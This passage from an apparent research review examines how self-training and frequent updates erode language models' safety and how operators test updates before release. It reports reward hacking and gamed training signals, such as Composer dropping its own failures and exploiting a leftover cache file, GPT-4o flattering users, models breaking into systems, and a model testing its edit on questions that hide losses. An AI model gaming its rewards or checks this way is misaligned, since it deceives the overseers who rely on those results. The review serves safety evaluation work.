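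*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) partly explains why learning to cheat on tests could affect a model's other behaviour. A model can fit bad examples either by becoming generally misaligned or by misbehaving only on that kind of task. The general solution reaches a lower loss and is less affected by small disturbances, so training tends to find it. Adding a KL penalty can steer training towards the narrow solution.

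Betley and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so the effect does not depend on reinforcement learning and could occur in a self-training loop. But their examples were all bad, whereas exploits would probably make up a small share of a loop's training examples. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, so screening the loop's examples is not a complete defence.

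The evidence on inoculation is mixed. In a test by Khalifa and colleagues, inoculation nearly eliminated hacking after training but slowed the learning of real solutions. Golechha and colleagues consider their own results inconclusive. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to get the same effect by first training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not prevent emergent misalignment.

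### Does self-training weaken refusals?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that it could weaken a safety-trained model's refusals. An operator who trains a model only on correct answers to harmless questions runs a similar risk.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested this on models that had trained themselves. Four came from Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents coding tasks, solves them and learns from the solutions that a Python interpreter confirms. The table shows their safety before and after:

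| Starting model | Safe answers, HarmBench | Safe answers, SALAD-Bench | Requests for malicious code refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

HarmBench has 400 harmful requests, so a drop of a few points could be chance, but SALAD-Bench has about 21,000 and shows the same decline in all four models. Shao and colleagues also repeated the training for 200 steps and tested safety every ten steps. It fell gradually, so there was no single bad update for a filter to catch.

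Part of the decline may reflect greater skill, because an answer to a harmful request can count as safe if it is useless, and a more capable model gives fewer useless answers. Greater skill would not explain the drop in refusals of malicious code. The two general models had also never had the usual assistant training, so their results are weak evidence of how well a finished assistant would keep its refusals.

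An agent that operates a computer changed more visibly. Before self-training, it refused to insert a horrifying picture into a normal video to frighten viewers. Afterwards, it opened an image editor and started work. Across all risky tasks, the share it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. That share rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell on one other kind of task.

#### Agents that learn without weight updates

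This kind of decline can occur even when the weights are frozen. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents store notes from harmless web tasks and consult three of them at each step. They then gave the agents harmful requests. As a control, they replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length.

| Model | Harmful requests carried out: no notes | With notes | With other text of the same length |
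|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes weakened refusals. Notes about harmless tasks show how to open, click and finish, but contain no examples of stopping. If every question in a self-training loop is harmless, the accepted answers have the same bias, which may be why refusals weaken there too.

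Other agents with frozen weights show the same trade-off. In *SEABench* (2026), agents that learned from experience completed 47.2% of their tasks, up from 35.7%, but safety failures rose from 833 to 1,105 in 3,435 attempts. Shao and colleagues found that a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter model refused 99.4% of malicious requests, but 54.4% once it could use strategies from its earlier work. Telling the agent to treat those strategies as references raised refusals to 66.9%.

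### Is erosion inevitable?

Some studies find that on-policy training erodes safety little. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics or code. On average, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward lowered the share of harmful answers by 3 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 25 points.

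The average conceals differences between models, however. These are the shares of harmful answers on the largest of their five test sets, with 1,000 requests:

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 9.9% | 15.7% |
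| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, two versions | 62.6% | 52.6% and 38.0% |

The improvement comes from a mathematics model that started with very poor safety. The assistants that were safest at the start became slightly less safe, and the decline for the largest is well beyond sampling error. Reinforcement learning still harmed safety far less than supervised fine-tuning did, but the supervised models had learned from other models' reasoning, so the comparison does not cover fine-tuning on a model's own answers.

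Cho and colleagues also explain when safety should survive. For a given question, let $g$ be the chance that a way of answering succeeds and $s$ the chance that it is safe. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the change in the share of safe answers is at most

$$\frac{\left|\mathrm{Cov}\big(s,\, e^{g/\beta}\big)\right|}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{g/\beta}\big]}$$

where both averages are over the original model's answers. This is the permission-check example in general form: if safe and unsafe approaches succeed equally often, the bound is zero. But the proof treats each question separately, while in a real model, training on mathematics changes weights that also affect refusals.

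Chen and colleagues found more forgetting with training on stored answers than with reinforcement learning, and their average included two safety tests. We therefore can't assume that a loop that trains on stored answers has the same protection.

Self-training can improve safety if the training loop rewards safe behaviour. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), agents learned from their own failed attempts, including unsafe ones. After two rounds, all six sizes of Qwen3 tested were safer, and none had started refusing everything.

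### Safety examples in replay

If the harmless training examples contain no refusals, an operator can add some. Shao and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter Absolute-Zero model a short round of safety training after its self-training. Its share of safe answers on HarmBench had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5%, and the safety training raised it to 62.75%, recovering 13 of the 18 lost answers.

Stronger refusal training can make a model refuse too much. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political persuasion. Refusals of such requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and unsafe answers on three broader tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But the model refused 74% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 2%.

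The choice of examples reduced this cost considerably. Each of these changes comes from a separate comparison by López-Ávila and colleagues:

- Using the model's own checked answers instead of another model's reduced needless refusals from 15.2% to 5.2%.
- Pairing each harmful request with a similar harmless one reduced needless refusals from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful requests fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

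*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for two Llama models. Mixing an equal number of harmless requests that look like attacks into the training data restored much of the lost helpfulness, but raised the attack success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points.

Training on newly generated answers may help here, as it does with forgetting. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that when a model generated its own safety data, correcting it on its current answers preserved its reasoning ability better than training it on a fixed set.

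Replay has limits, though. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) added 500 safe examples to a fine-tuning set that also contained harmful ones. The model still scored 84.5 on a safety test where lower is better, compared with 1.0 for a method that limits how much fine-tuning can change the tokens most important for safety.

General training in good values does not necessarily stop reward hacking. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), training on exploitable tasks raised the hacking rate of gpt-oss-20b from 3% to 38% on programming problems that no honest program can pass. Versions first trained in good character also learned to hack. Devoting about a quarter of each training step to questions about the model's principles did not reduce the hacking.

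### Checks on reasoning and behaviour

Xinyu Zhang's arithmetic checks, described earlier, reject solutions that reach the right answer through unsound steps. Shortcuts need a different check, because each step may be correct. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to copy answers from a hint in the question. They exposed the copying by replacing the hint with a wrong one, which made the model fail. They also cut its reasoning short to see how soon it could give an accepted answer, since a model that copies needs little reasoning.

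*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a second model to judge each step of an agent's work, so that training can skip the bad ones. The method is meant to let a model learn from the good steps in failed attempts; in 20 such attempts, at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. An operator could also apply it to successful attempts, to exclude steps where the agent skipped a permission check.

All checks on reasoning assume that the written reasoning reflects what the model does, but Golechha and colleagues found a case where it did not. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with a KL penalty still learned to hack, but its reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A penalty meant to limit drift may therefore make hacking harder to detect.

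Behaviour therefore needs separate tests, and they have to cover the right behaviour. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost only 7 points on HarmBench, but it almost stopped refusing requests for malicious code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate on a standard set of eight questions can misbehave in different ways. The benchmark it proposes compares each model with one trained on harmless data and measures capability separately, so that a confused answer does not count as a malicious one.

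Even extensive testing can miss serious problems. After Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises in 2026, Anthropic reported that it had seen no sign of misalignment that severe in its pre-release audits. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the permitted limits.

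## How do operators decide whether an update is safe to release?

Cursor, which makes an AI programming assistant, has released new versions of its model, Composer, as often as every five hours. Composer learns from users' reactions instead of verified answers. But Cursor, like the operator of a self-training loop, must decide whether new weights are good enough to replace the old ones after only a few hours of testing.

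### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the cycle in March 2026:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version and turns those responses into rewards. One cycle uses billions of tokens.
2. The trainer calculates a change to all the model's weights, not just an adapter.
3. The new version takes a set of automatic tests, including CursorBench, the company's own benchmark of software engineering.
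4. If no score has fallen significantly, Cursor releases the new version.

The short cycle keeps the training data on-policy or nearly on-policy. Jackson and colleagues add that each update needs a large batch because the rewards are noisy.

An A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, measured the effect of updates on Composer 1.5. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The published results don't include sample sizes or margins of error. They suggest that frequent updates can make users happier, but they don't show that the code was correct more often, because a user may keep an edit that contains a bug.

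Cursor also found two exploits. The trainer initially discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. A loop that trains only on accepted answers doesn't have this weakness, since it ignores both discarded and rejected answers. But if a loop also trains against rejected answers, any rule that drops examples, including letting a verifier abstain, can reward the model for getting its failures dropped.

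In the second exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor noticed this while monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward. A test that scored only completed edits could have missed the problem, because the remaining edits would have been the safer ones.

#### What has changed since

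Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026) reported that Cursor would unveil Composer 2 on March 19, so the A/B results concern the previous version. Composer 2.5 followed in May. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* does not mention real-time training but describes new exploits. In one training task, the model had to rebuild a deleted function, but it recovered part of it from a leftover cache file. Cursor found this with AI agents that monitor training.

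In July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). On November 30, Cursor's product became Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). It is unclear whether the five-hour updates continue.

#### Do the large laboratories do this too?

In May 2025, OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in ChatGPT a year earlier. The update of April 25, 2025 made the model flatter its users, and OpenAI began rolling back that update three days later.

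That update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. The automatic tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update.

Other companies may update their models more often than they announce, so a lack of announcements does not show that their released weights stay fixed.

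### The steps of a release test

A nightly loop that trains an adapter could test each update as follows:

1. **Save the current version.** The operator stores the adapter and a record of the examples that produced it.
2. **Give the new version a fixed exam.** The exam covers the tasks the model practises, and its questions never enter training.
3. **Check old skills and behaviour.** These tests cover subjects the loop does not practise, refusals, the variety of answers, and how often the model finishes a task or asks a question.
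4. **Compare the scores with two earlier models.** One is the version now in use, and the other is the base model.
5. **Release in stages.** A small share of users gets the new version first, and the operator watches for complaints and unusual behaviour before extending it.
6. **Roll back if necessary.** The operator restores the saved adapter.

Keeping test questions out of the training data takes some care, because users may ask the same questions. Exact copies are easy to remove, but searching for them will miss reworded versions.

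The exam also needs questions that the current model gets right. If it contains only questions the model has failed, the model's score can't fall, so the exam can't detect damage.

Operators need to compare each update with both the base model and the previous version. Suppose the base model scores 60%, last night's version 75% and tonight's 65%. Tonight's version is better than the base model, but it has lost two thirds of the earlier gain. Operators who compare only with last night's version can miss a slow decline.

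Staged release can provide far more data than most test sets. Suppose users keep 80% of a programming assistant's edits, and an update raises this to 81.8%, a relative increase of 2.28%. An A/B test with about 7,300 edits per version would have an 80% chance of detecting the change if the edits were independent. In practice it would need more, because edits from the same user tend to be similar. A popular product can collect this many edits quickly, but a small operator may not be able to. OpenAI also found that users may prefer a version that is worse in ways they don't notice.

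Rollback is simple if the operator has kept every adapter as a separate file. If Tuesday's update is bad and the operator notices on Friday, the safer course is to restore Monday's adapter and retrain on the later examples after checking them. Removing only Tuesday's change is not enough, because the later updates started from the damaged model. The operator should also delete the bad examples from the replay store, or the next update will train on them again.

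### How many questions does the exam need?

If a model answers a share $p$ of all possible questions correctly, its score on a random sample of $n$ questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model has 60% accuracy, its score on a 50-question exam has a standard error of 6.9 percentage points, so about 95% of such exams would give a score between 46% and 74%. If two versions each take a different set of 50 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 9.8 points.

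Kongsilp's daily test had 50 tasks. A test of that size can detect a sudden collapse, such as the fall from above 50 to near zero in some of the self-judged runs, but not a drop of two points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of $\delta$, using the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

independent questions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For $p = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.02$, this is about 9,400 questions per version.

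#### Why the same questions should go to both versions

Some questions are harder than others, so one version of the model may score higher just because its questions were easier. Giving both versions the same questions removes this source of error. The difference between their scores then depends only on the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong.

Let $b$ be the share of questions that only the old version gets right, and $c$ the share that only the new version gets right. The drop in accuracy is $b - c$, and the number of questions needed is about

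$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

For a drop of two points:

| Only the old version right | Only the new version right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 9% | 3,900 |
| 6% | 4% | 1,950 |
| 3% | 1% | 780 |

Pairing the two versions' results on each question helps a lot because, after one night of training, the versions usually agree on most questions. If their results were unrelated, they would differ on about 48% of the questions and pairing would not help. Random sampling can also change a model's answer from one attempt to the next, but the operator can reduce this noise by asking each question several times.

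#### Why a pass may mean little

If operators block an update only after a statistically significant decline, a less precise test makes an update that lowers performance more likely to pass. Suppose two versions get the same score on separate sets of 50 questions, and the difference between their scores has a standard error of 9.8 points. The new version could still be up to 16 points worse, at the one-sided 95% confidence limit.

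A safer rule is to release an update only if the results rule out a loss larger than the operator will accept. If the current and updated models answer the same 2,000 questions and their results differ on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference in their scores is 0.7 points. If the scores are equal, the operator can rule out a loss of more than about 1.2 points.

*In-Cell Learning* notes that its statistical test ignores that both versions answered the same questions. This makes the test less likely to report a false difference, but also makes it too easy to conclude that nothing changed.

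### How can a model pass every test and still decline?

Suppose each update lowers the model's accuracy by half a percentage point. A rule that flags significant declines on the 50-question exam would flag 2.8% of these updates and 2.5% of harmless ones, so the operator could hardly tell the two apart. After 50 updates, the model would have lost 25 points, even if each new version looked as good as the last.

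Comparing each version with the base model reveals a gradual decline because the base model stays fixed. If each update loses half a point, the measured loss is 5 points after ten updates and 25 after 50. The test also needs to be large enough to detect the loss. If both models answered the same 2,000 questions, the operator would probably notice it within about six updates. If each answered a different set of 50, the loss would have to reach about 27 points, after 55 updates, before the operator had an 80% chance of detecting it.

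*In-Cell Learning* reports small losses that single tests can miss. Its method occasionally rounds the updated weights to create a new compressed model file. Average scores fell in all five of the rounding steps that the researchers measured, by a mean of 0.80 ± 0.24 points. In one rounding step, scores on four standard tests changed by −1.3, −2.0, −1.5 and +1.3 points, each within one standard error, and an earlier draft of the paper concluded that the step caused no measurable loss.

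Frequent tests also produce false alarms. An operator who tests one harmless update per night at the 2.5% level should expect about nine false alarms a year. Repeating the test on new questions before rejecting an update would remove most of them.

### Why does an exam wear out?

A fixed exam makes scores comparable over time, but choosing versions by those scores favors ones that did well by chance. Suppose an operator trains ten candidates, all with a true accuracy of 60%, and releases the one with the highest score on 50 questions. If their errors are independent, the released version scores about 71% on average, though its accuracy for users is still 60%.

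The same thing can happen with one candidate per night. If the operator releases a version only when it beats the current one, a version that happens to suit those 50 questions stays in use longer than its overall quality justifies. The exam score rises over the months partly through luck, because the operator uses the results to choose which weights to keep, even though the questions never enter training.

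The operator can keep a second test for occasional checks and never use it to choose between candidate updates. Replacing some of the test questions also helps, provided the base model and the current version are tested on the new ones too. The operator can also record how many versions have taken each test, since the more there are, the more likely it is that one scored well by luck.

### When a model edits and tests itself

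Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, used several of these precautions in an unusual form of self-improvement. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model examined its failed maths answers and wrote Python code to change its own weights. It used no gradients. Each session went as follows:

1. The model received its marked answers to 256 practice problems. Most of its failures were answers that ran out of tokens.
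2. It studied its weights and internal activations, and wrote an edit.
3. It tested the edit by answering practice problems with and without it, using the same problems and random seeds.
4. If it kept an edit, the researchers' software tested it once on 256 reserved problems, with two answers to each.
5. The model saw the result and decided whether to submit the edit or withdraw it.

In the first eight sessions, the model withdrew five times. It found no edit worth keeping in three sessions, and in two it gave up its edit after a gain of only 0.2 points on the reserved problems. The researchers then tested the three submitted edits on 490 unseen problems, with eight answers to each:

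| Session | Gain on the reserved problems | Gain on the unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 8 | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are well beyond chance, but the gain in session 1 is not. The most successful edit uniformly raised one setting in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, so at least part of the improvement came from more answers finishing within the token limit.

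The table also shows that a single check can miss large differences between edits. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 scored the same on the reserved problems, but in the final test one was almost useless and the other was the best of all. Different token limits may explain part of this, since the check allowed 4,096 tokens per answer and the final test allowed 16,384.

Fan and colleagues report that the accuracy of the model in use only rose over the eight sessions. But each session started from the base model and compared its edit with that model, not with the edit already in use. A rule that required each new edit to beat the current one on the reserved problems would have rejected the edit from session 8, whose result was 2.5, compared with 6.6 for the edit in use. The steady rise therefore depended partly on the order in which the edits appeared, and the experiment does not show what happens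 when edits accumulate.

Testing both versions on the same problems made the final test much more precise. For session 8, the 95% interval runs from 5.0 to 8.1 points, which implies a standard error of about 0.8 points. If each version had been tested on separate problems, the standard error would have been between 1.1 and 3.1 points, depending on how similar the eight answers to each problem were.

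A model's own tests can be misleading. In an earlier experiment without the reserved problems, the same model submitted an edit that had gained 7.3 points on 39 practice problems, some of which it had used to find the edit. The edit gained 1.1 points on the 490 unseen problems, again with a higher token limit.

A 9-billion-parameter model tested its edit only on problems that it already got wrong, so the test could not detect any loss of accuracy. After it submitted the edit, its accuracy on unseen problems fell from 47.5% to zero. An operator should therefore not let a model choose the questions used to test its own update.

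Fan and colleagues also asked the 27-billion-parameter model to repair a copy of itself in which they had replaced a small block of weights with noise. The repair raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0%, while the undamaged model scored 58.5%. This result is impressive as a diagnosis, but restoring a saved copy would have recovered all the lost accuracy. Fan and colleagues recommend that every self-modified model be tested for safety as well as skill, and then approved by a person before anyone uses it.

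### Can a limit on the weights replace a test?

*In-Cell Learning* gives outsiders a way to verify how far an update has moved a model's weights, using the rounding in compressed models. A 4-bit model stores each weight as one of 16 codes. Each code stands for a fixed level multiplied by a scale that a block of weights shares. Many slightly different weights round to the same code.

Suppose a stored weight stands for 0.20 and the neighbouring levels are 0.10 and 0.30. Any value between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.20, so an update can move the weight to 0.24 without changing its code, but not to 0.26.

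The method calculates each updated weight as

$$w = \hat w + M \tanh(u)$$

Here $\hat w$ is the stored weight and $M$ is the distance to the nearer edge of the permitted range. Training adjusts $u$ through two thin matrices, as in an ordinary adapter. Since $\tanh(u)$ lies between −1 and 1, training cannot move the weight outside the range. In the example, a 1% safety margin at each edge sets $M$ to 0.049, so the weight stays between 0.151 and 0.249.

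An outsider can verify an update by rounding the new weights with the original scales and comparing the resulting codes with those in the released file. The check must use the original scales because doubling every scale would double every weight without changing the codes. The update is a separate file, so removing it restores the released model exactly.

The researchers used this method in two runs to teach an 8-billion-parameter model six sets of facts, one after another. After every update in both runs, all 6.9 billion weights subject to the limit still rounded to their original codes. They also taught a smaller model six sets in two runs, without ever rounding the updated weights into a new file. In each of those runs, one weight out of 1.4 billion moved outside its range at the sixth update. People chose all the facts, so none of these runs was a self-training loop.

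#### What the limit does not guarantee

Billions of small weight changes can add up to a very different model. In one case, an update went wrong during ordinary training, and the model was still useless after researchers moved every weight back into its permitted range. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, was 2.1 million, compared with less than 30 for the original model.

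Successful updates also had side effects. Over six updates and the rounding steps between them, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points, including 8.2 after the first set of facts. This agrees with the toy experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, in which the size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly.

The model also became less able to learn. In one run, immediately after training on each set of facts, it recalled 76% of the first set but only 38% of the sixth. The check on the weights passed every time, because it measures neither learning nor forgetting.

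Checking that every weight is within its limit does not test what an update teaches. *In-Cell Learning* points out that true facts and deliberately misleading ones can pass this check equally well. Attackers have already used the same rounding gaps to make a model behave differently before and after compression. The paper therefore recommends running the full set of behavioural tests on the updated model, even when it passes the weight check.
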